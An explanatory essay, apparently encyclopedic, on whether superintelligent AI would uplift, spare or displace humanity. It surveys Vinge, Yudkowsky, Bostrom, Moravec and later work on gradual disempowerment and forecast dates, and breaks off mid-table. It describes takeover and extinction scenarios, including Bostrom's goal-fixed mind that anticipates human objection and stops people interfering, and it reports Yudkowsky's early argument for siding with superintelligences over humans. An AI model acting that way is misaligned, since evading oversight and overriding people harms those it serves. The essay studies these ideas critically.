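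Yudkowsky thought that adults could become more intelligent too. He wrote in *Singularity Analysis* that extra neurons in one part of the brain would make that part's work faster and easier, and would let a person perceive finer detail. He suggested that someone who has heard a hundred words and discovered letters has an advantage that hearing a trillion words does not provide. He considered this highly probable but hard to prove without further experiments.

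His "Algernon's law", named after the mouse in a Daniel Keyes story, seems to count against easy gains in intelligence. It holds that any simple change that greatly raised human intelligence must have had a drawback for survival or reproduction, or evolution would already have made it. But a drawback that mattered to hunter-gatherers may not matter now. For example, the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and people with plenty of food could easily feed a larger brain.

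Damien Sullivan suggested, more modestly, that the rest of humanity could keep up with the people at the front, though perhaps only after education was transformed. He had learned algebra at ten and calculus at thirteen without feeling particularly gifted, and remembered with horror that his school had taught the same history every year. Better teaching would help people understand more without increasing their brains' capacity.

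A superintelligence could also upload people and run them faster. In a post preserved by Finney and colleagues, Vinge pointed out that this would produce only weak superhumanity, because the uploads "would not become much greater within themselves". Even if they lived forever, they would stay within the limits of their original design unless someone rewrote them.

None of these methods appears to break a law of nature, and a superintelligence would by definition be far better at neuroscience than any neuroscientist. It is therefore easier to believe that it could uplift humans than that it would be willing to.

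### Good's rule

Good had called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". If he was right, people could not order a superintelligence to uplift them and would depend on its goodwill.

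Vinge found some hope in another idea of Good's, the Meta-Golden Rule, which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He clearly remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had published it, and he asked readers for help in his notes. The *Whole Earth Review* version of the essay omits the rule.

People have a practical reason to follow the ordinary golden rule, because someone they treat well may return the favour, but humans could do very little for a superintelligence in return. Vinge called Good's rule wonderful and paradoxical, and reported that most of his friends did not believe in it because its benefit was so hard to state. He thought that if humans managed to follow it, that might be some indication of how plausible such kindness is in this universe.

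Humans have so far followed Good's rule poorly. Some countries forbid experiments on great apes, but farmers worldwide slaughter around 80 billion land animals a year. Even people who are very kind to animals seldom try to make them smarter. A superintelligence could therefore follow the rule by treating humans decently, without making them smarter.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky described an arrangement that would give superintelligences an incentive to help their creators. Each superintelligence gives a quintillionth of its capacity to the species that created it, because one species in a quintillion can check how earlier superintelligences behaved before creating its own. Such a species would presumably go ahead only if the earlier ones had behaved well. Yudkowsky gave this "Mortal/Singularity Compact" a low probability.

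A quintillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 million watts, roughly what one medium-sized power station produces. If a superintelligence controlled a hundred billion stars like the Sun, a quintillionth of their output would be about two million times humanity's current energy use. If the superintelligence had even a very small amount of goodwill, that could therefore be enough to support humans in comfort.

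### Yudkowsky's allegiance

In his comment for Hanson, Yudkowsky warned readers that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity". If he had to choose between humans and superintelligences, he would side with the superintelligences. He had an argument for this:

1. Moral questions have true answers, which do not depend on what anyone happens to want.
2. A superintelligence would be better than humans at finding those answers.
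3. It would also act on them, because goals with a real justification would survive its repeated redesign of itself, while goals that programmers had imposed would not.
4. Whatever it did with humanity would therefore be right.

He accepted the consequences of this view, writing that if superintelligences exterminated people, they would have reasons so compelling that the victims would agree if someone upgraded them first. To people who doubted that anything was truly good, he replied that if nothing has value, no choice can be a mistake, so a mind loses nothing by acting as though some goal is worth finding.

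That answer assumes that things can matter only if they matter objectively. But most parents would want their children to live even if philosophers never proved that this was good. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he "could be suicidally wrong" if morality depended on the observer.

He could not conclude from his argument whether a superintelligence would uplift people, because he did not know what the true morality was. He thought the answer depended on whether superintelligences would need atoms or still care about efficiency, whether they would consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade people by force.

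| Do they need matter or care about efficiency? | Do they value humans? | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | They die. |
| Yes | Yes | They become superintelligent or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient. |
| No | Yes | They become superintelligent at once if the superintelligences are willing to force them, and otherwise live in simulated worlds until they are ready. |
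| No | No | They get all the computing capacity they want, or the superintelligences leave them alone. |

Yudkowsky said that he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and that they changed every month.

He thought it implausible that superintelligences would settle among humans and help only those who asked. He expected them either to ignore humanity or to care about it and remake the world accordingly. But doctors care about their patients and still wait for their consent. A superintelligence could do the same if it valued people's choices as well as their welfare.

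Vinge found Yudkowsky's enthusiasm appealing, and wrote that its appeal was a reason for him to be careful. He noted that many of the most successful ideologies had claimed that a change was both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true.

### Park benches

In the same discussion, Bostrom contradicted the third step of Yudkowsky's argument. He called it a mistake to think that any sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" and pursue some worthy goal. He wrote that such a tendency was at most a law of human psychology, and that a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He gave the example of a mind that cares only about making park benches.

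This mind might know more about ethics than any philosopher. It could predict which of its actions people would condemn and use that knowledge to stop them from interfering. But learning that an act is wrong would give it a reason to refrain only if it already cared about right and wrong. It would have no reason to uplift humans, because it could use their atoms to make benches, and smarter humans would be better at resisting.

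Under Bostrom's track hypothesis, whether a superintelligence uplifted humans would depend on whether its makers wanted it to and whether they made a serious mistake in giving it their values.

### From finding the good to designing it

Yudkowsky adopted this view gradually. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that most supporters wanted to share the singularity with as much of humanity as possible. He wrote that billions of deaths "would probably count as at least a partial failure", while complete failure meant the end of all intelligent life in the Solar System. He feared that a nanotechnology war would cause this, and wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably 2005, to prevent it. The AI would then decide for itself what to do.

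In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky wanted designers to take responsibility for the AI's goals, but he rejected a list of rules because programmers would make mistakes in it and the AI would then defend them. He proposed that the AI should treat its goals as an imperfect description of what its makers had meant, so that it would welcome a programmer's correction as new information instead of resisting it as an attack.

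This left open what the makers should mean. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. It would act only where people's improved wishes agreed. He gave the example of a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. If the man knew more, he would ask for box B.

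The proposal makes uplift depend on what people would want if they were more intelligent, rather than on what they want now. The superintelligence would have to work out what a more intelligent version of each person would say, and that version might well be pleased with its own intelligence. A person who is afraid of uplift could reasonably object that the superintelligence had consulted the wrong person. But present wishes are an imperfect guide too, because most people know very little about what they would be refusing.

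By the time Horgan interviewed him for *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky was saying that outcomes were "not good by default" and that making them good would require hard work that the key people might have no immediate incentive to do. He still mentioned the possibility that all sufficiently advanced AIs are inevitably nice, but described it as one of several conceivable worlds in which his institute's work had been unnecessary.

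In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that developers cannot choose an AI's goals with current methods. Developers train a system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and nobody knows exactly what goals it ends up with. The book compares this to evolution, which favoured people who sought energy-rich food and produced a species that enjoys sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expected a superintelligence with similarly distorted goals to use matter for those goals rather than to keep people alive, let alone uplift them.

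Yudkowsky's prediction changed less than his view of whether the outcome would be good. In 1998 he thought that superintelligences might take humans apart for their atoms, and that they would have good reasons if they did. In 2025 he expected them to kill everyone for the sake of something worthless.

Paul Christiano has argued that even an AI with mostly alien goals might keep a little concern for people, and that this would be enough to keep them alive because humans need only a tiny share of the available resources. Soares answered that a slight concern would probably also be a distorted one, so the AI would preserve something resembling humans instead of giving actual humans what they want. Dog breeders, for example, are fond of dogs but have bred pugs that struggle to breathe. Uplift requires more than survival does, because the superintelligence would have to understand and share people's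 own idea of an improvement.

### Humans who raise themselves

People would not have to rely on a superintelligence's goodwill if they became superintelligent themselves. Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was very likely an easier route than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in the human brain. Improving the brain should be simpler than discovering how a mind works and then building one. He believed that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test in 1993.

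He listed projects that might lead further, from better software for group work to computers that people could carry. One was to allow teams of humans and computers to enter chess tournaments.

Chess players soon tried teaming up with computers. In June 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match with a computer at each man's side and drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, because they were better at managing their machines. But chess programs kept getting stronger, and today a human partner rarely improves on a top program's moves.

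Evidence from tasks less narrow than chess points the same way. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 paper. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Teams tended to beat that standard when the person was better at the task, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. Amplification of this kind may therefore stop working well once the machine overtakes its user, when people would need it most.

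Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than AI, but was disappointed. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplification would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from nothing might be kinder than an enhanced human, whose deepest motives come from "fang and talon".

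In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky considered whether everyone could agree to rise together so that no elite would form. He found this only very slightly plausible because he expected cheaters to break any such agreement.

### Merger with machines

Kurzweil expects people to avoid being left behind by connecting their brains to AI. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept his earlier dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He predicts that during the 2030s, microscopic robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect its outer layers to remote computers. He expects people will then think partly with artificial neurons, and that by 2045 they will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold.

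Existing brain implants are very far from this. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, described a man whose ALS had made his speech almost impossible to understand. They had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. A computer turned his attempts to talk into text from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and got more than 97% of the words right. He could hold conversations at about 32 words per minute, around a fifth of normal speed.

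Elon Musk's company Neuralink had 21 people in its trials by January 2026. Its implant lets paralysed people move a cursor by thinking about the movement. The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, reached 8 bits per second on a standard test of cursor control, compared with about 10 for the company's engineers using a mouse.

Vinge had discussed such connections in 1993. He thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and that a link to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second. Arbaugh's rate is less than a tenth of the lower figure. Both devices also carry signals mainly out of the brain, whereas Kurzweil's plan depends equally on sending thoughts in. The best attempts at sending signals in are crude. In 2021 a Spanish team reported that 96 electrodes in the visual cortex had let a blind woman recognise some letters and the edges of objects.

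These implants matter a great deal to the people who have them, but they restore abilities that most people already have. None makes its user more intelligent than other people. The technology could improve quickly, especially if AI does the research. But if AI does the research, it comes before the merger, and humans are again relying on its help.

Yudkowsky told Horgan something similar. He did not think merger was likely to produce the first superhuman minds, and he compared it to making robotic exoskeletons for horses. Engineers needed a hundred years of progress after inventing the car to begin building those, he said, and a horse wearing one would still lose a race to a car. The comparison is a persuasive argument that superhuman machines will come before merger, but it is less persuasive about whether merger will ever be worthwhile, because a person may want to become more capable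 without needing to outperform machines.

After a millionfold expansion, the artificial part of a mind would perform 999,999 of every million operations, which raises the question of whether the original person would still be doing the thinking. Kurzweil answers that the change will be gradual, and that people already survive the steady replacement of the matter in their bodies.

### The embryo and the child

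Mike Lorrey's argument that nobody ever reaches the singularity is similarly reassuring. He drew a chart on which people always place themselves at the level marked "human". That level rises as they advance, and the superhuman remains "'todays' ideal for improvement". He also expected people to extend the word "human" to more primitive creatures as they learned to communicate with them. On this view, uplifted people would see their former selves as earlier versions of the same kind of being.

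Vinge answered with the comparison to a four-cell embryo that grows into a child. The comparison is even stronger than he made it, because an embryo at that stage can still split into twins, so it is not yet bound to become any particular child. Minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves would be in the same position, and Vinge thought such minds would cast doubt on the idea of a lasting self. He conceded that Lorrey's word "horizon" has one advantage, which is that it implies change continues.

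The example also has a weakness, because an embryo has no memories or plans and so loses nothing it cared about when it becomes a child. A better comparison is between a woman of eighty and the child she was at four. She remembers almost nothing from that age and shares few of the child's wishes, yet nearly everyone considers them the same person.

The philosopher Thomas Reid described the difficulty with such cases in 1785. An old general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. The officer remembered being beaten as a boy, but the general has forgotten it. If memory makes a person the same over time, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. Many philosophers now reply that an unbroken chain of overlapping memories and intentions is enough to make them the same person.

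A series of small improvements can replace almost all of a mind. If a mind keeps 99% of its memories and character through each improvement, about 37% of the original remains after 100 improvements and less than 1% after 500, though each version would recognise the one before it. Lorrey is right about how this would feel to the person who went through it, but the final version would feel that it had survived whether or not the original had survived in any sense worth caring about.

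Vinge asked in 1993 what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have with "the soul that it was originally". In 1998, he wrote that he could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but would have to become something much greater to live for a billion. He did not object to this, but noted that immortality was no longer quite the goal it had seemed. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he could sympathise with himself a subjective century later, and that this later self could sympathise with one a century after that. He wanted to live longer, but could not imagine being himself a trillion years later.

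In 1998 he had expected uplift to weaken even the wish to remain oneself. He doubted that hope and fear, which depend on uncertainty, would survive in a mind that knew the probability of every outcome. The fear of changing one's personality would disappear too, leaving no reason not to redesign oneself completely. He thought it was wishful thinking for people to expect their future selves to still enjoy chocolate.

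Bostrom's argument about goals also applies here. If someone's wish to remain recognisably herself is only a habit based on fear, she may well lose it as she becomes more intelligent. If it is one of her fundamental values, she will use her greater intelligence to protect it and will refuse improvements that threaten it, so she may have to stop well short of superintelligence.

Alexander Chislenko thought the problem came from an outdated idea of identity. Changing a familiar thing beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even if every change is an improvement, and he called this "death forward". He proposed that people think of themselves as processes instead of fixed objects. This may remove the fear, but it does not help a person decide which changes to accept, since a process can also go badly.

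Yudkowsky imagined a way to avoid the choice, though he gave it a low probability. If computing power were unlimited, superintelligences could archive each person at every stage of improvement and keep every copy running. One version would keep improving until nothing of the old personality remained, and another would stay exactly as human as before.

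## People who remain as they are

A person who remained as she was would live among minds far beyond her own. In Yudkowsky's scenario, superintelligences would look after her. People who refused uplift, or were never offered it, might have no such protector.

Vinge told Brin in 1998 that his kind of singularity unfortunately did not rule out the destruction of humanity. In 1993 he had suggested that extinction might not be the worst outcome, because superhuman minds could use human-level ones to run their lower functions. He also repeated Drexler's remark that governments with tools as powerful as nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Other writers thought that superintelligences might ignore people, live alongside them or leave them a protected territory.

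Benford expected most of humanity to take no part in the singularity. He wrote that a small group might advance beyond everyone else's view and that the majority would barely notice. He thought the group would still have to eat and repair its equipment, and would need protection from "outraged humanity" because envy is eternal. He expected the real change to happen where the two groups met.

If Benford was right, the people left behind would have some security. Vinge thought it plausible that the "transcendent critters", with infrastructure of their own, would soon have little need for the "stay-behinds". Both could be right at different times. Millions of people run the mines, power stations and chip factories that computers depend on today, so a superintelligence would at first need people. It would stop needing them once robots could run and repair these facilities and the factories that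 make robots.

### Limited AI

Superintelligences that did not need people might still have no reason to harm them. Nielsen defined a *Dominant AI* as one that seizes control of every area where people care about being dominant, and he thought it far from certain that superintelligent machines would do this. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. He called the alternative *Limited AI*, in which superintelligences take over some niche that humans hardly use and much of human life continues as before.

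Nielsen compared the relationship between people and a superintelligence to that between humans and bacteria, which both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth. Bacteria live on nearly every surface in the cities that people run. People might find uses for a superintelligence, as they have for the mould that produces penicillin.

Vinge liked the comparison and agreed that humans and superhumans could coexist in the same area. He wrote that people might not recognise a superhuman as intelligent and might take it for a force of nature. But he worried that even if the greatest minds moved somewhere more attractive, "second and third rate superhumans" might remain in human territory.

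The comparison is weaker when both sides compete for the same thing. People kill bacteria by the billion in milk, drinking water and wounds. Bacteria survive because some can divide every twenty minutes, they quickly evolve resistance to drugs, and many live where people never go, such as deep underground. Humans take about 25 years to produce a new generation and need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures.

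Wild mammals are closer to the position humans would be in. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that all wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, compared with 390 million for people and 630 million for livestock. People hunted some species to extinction, but many others declined because people wanted the land for farms, whether or not the farmers disliked the animals or even thought about them.

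Energy could cause a similar conflict even if a superintelligence brought its own supply. Suppose it starts with 1% of the energy humanity now uses, all of it from fusion reactors that nobody else wants, and doubles its use every two years. After about 25 years it would use 1,200 trillion watts. Nearly all of that would end up as heat, adding 2.4 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface. This is roughly the warming effect of the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air.

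A superintelligence could avoid this conflict by moving into space. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that left the planet alone would give up almost no energy. But if it surrounded the Sun with collectors, it would have to leave a gap on purpose, or the Earth would freeze. Under limited AI, people and the superintelligence therefore stop occupying separate niches once those niches grow large enough, and people then depend on the superintelligence choosing to spare them.

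### Growth against diffusion

Sandberg asked whether people who started behind would necessarily fall further behind. He reasoned that if technology builds on itself and advances faster than knowledge spreads, the differences between groups will grow. Richer groups can also afford more scientists and engineers, who speed up growth further. He cited evidence that researchers in developing countries could not afford important journals, and that those journals seldom accepted their papers because the researchers had few cited publications.

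Sandberg also described forces that reduce the differences. Scientists publish expensive results openly, so latecomers can skip the work that produced them. Someone who sells information still has it afterwards, and a group that teaches its neighbours gains better customers and partners. But he recognized that these forces might not help the poorest, because people with advanced information may trade it mainly with one another.

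In a simple model, the followers copy everything the leaders do after a fixed delay. The leaders are then ahead by a factor of 2^(delay / doubling time).

| Leaders' doubling time | Lead with a ten-year delay | Lead with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.4 times | 1.04 times |
| 2 years | 32 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1 million times | 4 times |

If others follow the leaders after a fixed delay, the leaders' absolute advantage grows over time but their relative advantage does not. When growth speeds up, the relative advantage also increases unless the delay shrinks at the same rate. Sandberg therefore thought it important to compare how fast new technologies spread with how fast they appear. He thought it was not obvious whether intelligence amplification would drive groups apart or bring them together, since it could make technologies both appear and spread faster.

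For people who remain as they are, the delay in learning what the leaders know can shrink only so far. Sandberg observed that as more people got access to information technology, the important difference between them became how well they could use it. Even if a superintelligence published everything it knew, an unenhanced reader would need years to study a small part of it. Finished products could spread much faster than knowledge, because people can take a drug without understanding its chemistry. Unenhanced people would then have access to the leaders' technology but depend on the leaders to supply it.

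Vinge expected geography to matter much less. He suggested that something like a third world might be spread throughout the world, perhaps "city block by city block", and expected this to cause acute social strain.

### Trade with someone who is better at everything

Sandberg's most hopeful argument relied on the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo published in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can specialise in the work where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest.

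Suppose a machine can grow 120 meals or write 60 songs in a day, while a woman can grow one meal or write one song. For each song written, the machine grows two fewer meals and the woman grows one fewer. If she trades a song to the machine's owner for a meal and a half, she gets half a meal more than she could have grown, and the owner has half a meal more than if the machine had written the song. Both gain from the trade, but she needs three meals a day, so she still starves.

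The law of comparative advantage guarantees only that she does better by trading than she would on her own. With enough good land she could grow much more than three meals a day, as farmers have long done, and refuse to trade if the terms were bad. In the example she has too little land, perhaps because machine owners could pay more for it. Comparative advantage does not protect people who have only their labour to sell, because they lack the means to live without trading.

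The United States had about 26 million horses and mules on its farms around 1918, and about three million by 1960. A horse could pull a plough as well as ever, but once tractors were cheap, its work was worth less than the cost of feeding and keeping it. Unlike horses, which had only their labour, people can own the machines that do the work, and they can vote.

Members of the Extropians list argued about competition with robots in a July 1993 issue of the Extropians Digest. Paul Whitmore complained of a "near-luddite strain of anxiety" on the subject. He reasoned that there would always be more possible goods than anyone could make, so humans could specialise in choosing between them. He compared humans to the United States, which consumed, and robots to Japan, which produced. Dave Krieger replied that the arrangement could not last, because Americans would eventually have spent "an entire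 continent of capital" on Walkmen and video recorders. Krieger was right about the principle, because choosing earns money only if someone else wants the chooser's opinion, and a customer who merely buys things needs another source of income.

Economic models of full automation suggest that the income would not come from wages. In Hanson's model of machine labour, wages rise at first because computers make human workers more productive. Once machines can replace people in most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, a woman who earned $30 an hour when machines became able to do her job would earn less than a dollar an hour ten years later. Over those ten years, the economy in Hanson's main example would grow about ninetyfold, so $10,000 in savings that grew at the same rate would become about $900,000.

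The outlook for wages is less bleak in Restrepo's model. Machines eventually do all the work that is essential for growth, though people may keep doing some of the rest. A worker's pay approaches the value of the computing power that could do the same job, which might be enough to live on if computing power has other valuable uses. But labour's share of total income falls towards zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of workers does not.

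In both models, people's prosperity therefore depends mostly on what they own. Hanson drew this conclusion in 1993 and advised people to spread their assets beyond their own labour. Moravec replied in the same issue of the Extropians Digest that most people probably had relatives who would not manage if they had to invest successfully to survive. He asked what people could do if their investments had fallen to zero and their labour was almost worthless.

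### Moravec's protected Earth

Moravec wanted voters to solve this problem. His book *Robot* (1998) describes a future in which unenhanced humans keep the Earth and superintelligences compete with one another in space. He had already set out most of the plan in *The Age of Robots* (1993).

He began with a gap in the usual picture of an economy in which robots make the goods and people entertain one another. Entertainers earn money because factory and farm workers spend their wages on entertainment. When robots replace those workers, the entertainers lose this income, because robots don't buy entertainment. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

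Shareholders would still have money, but Moravec doubted that a majority with votes and free time would put up with a hereditary class of owners. He expected voters to tax the robot companies and distribute the money through the pension system, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

The cost would be modest if the economy grew as much as he hoped. Paying $50,000 a year to each of today's 8.3 billion people would cost about $415 trillion, several times the world's present output. In an economy a thousand times as large as today's, a tax of about 0.4% of output would cover it. It would be harder to make sure that people could still collect the tax from companies far more intelligent than themselves.

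Moravec relied on several safeguards. Only humans would vote. Lawmakers would require each company to have human rights and competition law built into the part of its mind that decides which outcomes are desirable, so that it would not want to cheat. Law-abiding companies would jointly suppress any that went wrong, and those that grew too big would have to split up, which would prevent a singleton. People could improve their health and intelligence within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up the vote, the pension and the right to live on Earth, in return for a payment large enough to set up a home in space.

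He called the beings who had left "Exes". They would pay no taxes and obey no laws except those they chose to keep. He thought many would stay decent, since beings that live forever benefit from a good reputation. But any Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbours was "likely to be eaten", meaning others would take over its matter, energy and useful thoughts.

Moravec noticed weaknesses in the arrangement on Earth. Communities would have to learn to tax moderately or companies would leave. Companies would also study human psychology to win customers, and end up steering people "like adults redirecting toddlers". He treated this as a side effect of good service, but it threatens the whole plan because companies could probably influence how their customers vote, too.

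Competition also threatens people's income from companies. *We, robots?* (Dewdney, 1999), a review of Moravec's book, reported his prediction that companies that wasted money paying their owners would lose to companies that didn't. The same reasoning applies to companies that pay taxes, unless every government collects them. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) said that people would own these companies only nominally and might end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve.

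Hanson complained in 1993 that Moravec seemed torn between two visions, a peaceful socialist Earth and a ruthless scramble in space, and had simply put them in different places. Hanson did not think the real future would "equivocate so". Moravec conceded more than Hanson had asked for, writing in the Extropians Digest that in the easiest future the robots take over as soon as they can, "and biology is a dead duck", and that his plan merely "holds the fort a little longer".

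He then posted a draft of his next chapter, in which the Exes convert the matter around them into computers and the conversion spreads outwards at nearly the speed of light. The robots that defend the Earth cannot stop it, because it takes over the material they are made of. Humans may continue as simulations. Moravec estimated that storing a person and her surroundings would take 10¹⁸ bits and storing the world's population 10²⁸, while the matter in one human body could hold 10⁴⁵. A superintelligence could therefore preserve everyone as uploads using very little of its storage, but Moravec expected it to replay and alter their lives for its own purposes.

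The published book kept the warning that the "genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever", because something among the Exes would sooner or later "come back to bite", according to a passage Jim Fehlinger quoted on a transhumanist list in 2001. The protected Earth would therefore postpone the end of biological humanity, which Moravec did not much mind. In his *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he described intelligent machines as humanity's children and thought people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

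### Gradual disempowerment

In Moravec's plan, people lose their jobs but keep control through their votes, taxes and spending. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt that people could keep that control. It argues that incremental progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe, even if no AI sets out to harm people.

Their argument starts from the reasons the economy, culture and governments serve human interests at all. People influence these systems by voting and buying, but also because the systems need them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats too many of them loses revenue or faces strikes and mutinies. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, each company and government has a reason to switch, and people lose influence with every switch. The losses can also reinforce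 one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for weaker rules, and a government that depends on those companies' taxes has a reason to listen. The argument is close to Drexler's remark, which Vinge reported in 1993.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows the economic part of this scenario to the point where people without jobs cannot afford to survive. It suggests that governments would have to prevent this largely by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Moravec's pension would be one way to meet those needs.

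His examples show how much such a pension depends on who holds power. He pointed to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money and foreign workers already let many citizens live comfortably with undemanding jobs. These governments share their wealth widely, but they get more of their revenue from oil than from their citizens, and voters cannot remove the ruler in any of the three. Kuwait's elected parliament was the strongest in the Gulf until the emir dissolved it in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution.

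Retired people in democracies are a better example for Moravec. They do little paid work, but they have great political influence, and governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. The comparison is still imperfect, because retired people have working children and most workers expect to draw a pension later. A superintelligent company would have neither reason to support retired people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until one of them causes a catastrophe. It observes that both scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because a gradual loss gives people time to notice and resist. In October 2024, for example, American dockworkers closed ports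 from Maine to Texas for three days in a dispute over pay and automation, and their next contract kept the ban on fully automated terminals.

The dockworkers succeeded because the ports could not operate without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of influence. While they still had it, people could use it to pass laws that would protect them later. Those laws would have to remain in force even when machines did most of the work of the courts, the police and the army.

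## Dates, warning signs and the charge of wishful thinking

How long people have to pass such laws depends on when superintelligence arrives. Several early writers predicted dates for its arrival, and some of these have gone by.

Not all of the dates were forecasts. Yudkowsky's T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", but in his comment for Hanson he explained that this was a target. He called *The Plan to Singularity*, which had a later target of 2010, "an interventionist timeline" because he was describing how to change the future. He thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting the 2005 target if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. Nobody did, so the missed target is weak evidence about his judgement of the world.

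Yudkowsky did make a real forecast in an email of November 1996. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) estimated that the human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second and the computers of the day 10¹². Closing that 100,000-fold gap would take nearly 17 doublings, or about 25 years at one doubling every 18 months. Under his recursive Moore's law, computing speed would then reach infinity in three more years, which put the singularity at about 2025.

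Kurzweil's dates are the best known. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he argued in 2005 that trends in technology would let people emulate a human brain, and so create human-level AI, around 2029. He put the singularity in 2045.

| Writer | Date | Kind of statement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" in the twentieth century | Forecast | Failed |
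| Vinge, 1993 | Surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030 | Forecast | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity in about 2025 | Forecast | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Singularity in 2005 | Target | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Superhuman AI within five years, given a Manhattan Project and a brain's worth of computing power | Conditional forecast | Never tested |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Self-improving AI by 2010 | Target | Missed |
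| Broderick, 1998 | Singularity around 2050, perhaps as early as 2020 | Report of other people's forecasts | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI around 2029 | Forecast | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Forecast | Open |

Good gave a probability, so one miss does not prove that he judged badly. Vinge's abstract predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. People could still dispute whether the "means" existed by then, so his window of 2005 to 2030 is a better test. He gave those dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for the past three decades.

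Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast failed even though he was right about the hardware. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2018, three years ahead of his schedule, but it could not do a researcher's job. Vinge had warned in 1993 that he expected the software to need many false starts, so that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Yudkowsky himself said in his email that the arguments behind the date were "actually totally implausible". The version of "Staring into the Singularity" that Hanson quoted in 1998 put human-equivalent computers around 2035.

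Even the hardware estimates varied enormously. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, in which case computers fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, computers would close the smaller gap in 2007 and the larger one in 2042. A ten-million-fold disagreement about the brain's power therefore shifts the date by only 35 years, so a forecast can seem fairly precise even if the forecaster understands very little about the brain.

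Margins of error could be just as informal. Yudkowsky once explained that his real guess had been around 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened the range to 2005 to 2020 so that a singularity outside it no longer seemed very likely. He has since told people to regard anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name.

### Murphy's Counterpoint

All these dates assume that a singularity will happen. In September 1998, Vinge ranked no singularity as the second most likely outcome, after a very hard takeoff. He expected the hard takeoff to come from "fine-grained" distributed systems, in which a great many small processors work together. In the post, which Finney and colleagues preserve, he called such betting "really foolish now". He gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how likely he thought the second outcome was, except that he can't have put it above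 50%.

In his reply to More, Vinge imagined an analyst in 2050 who has to explain why it had always been obvious that machines would never equal people. The analyst blames software. Hardware had kept improving under Moore's law, but under "Murphy's Counterpoint" the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness.

A logarithm counts multiplications. The base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3, because 1,000 is three tens multiplied together, and the logarithm of a million is 6. Suppose a program runs on hardware rated at 1,000 and therefore has an effectiveness of 3. Each thousandfold improvement in the hardware has the following effect:

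| Hardware | Software effectiveness | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
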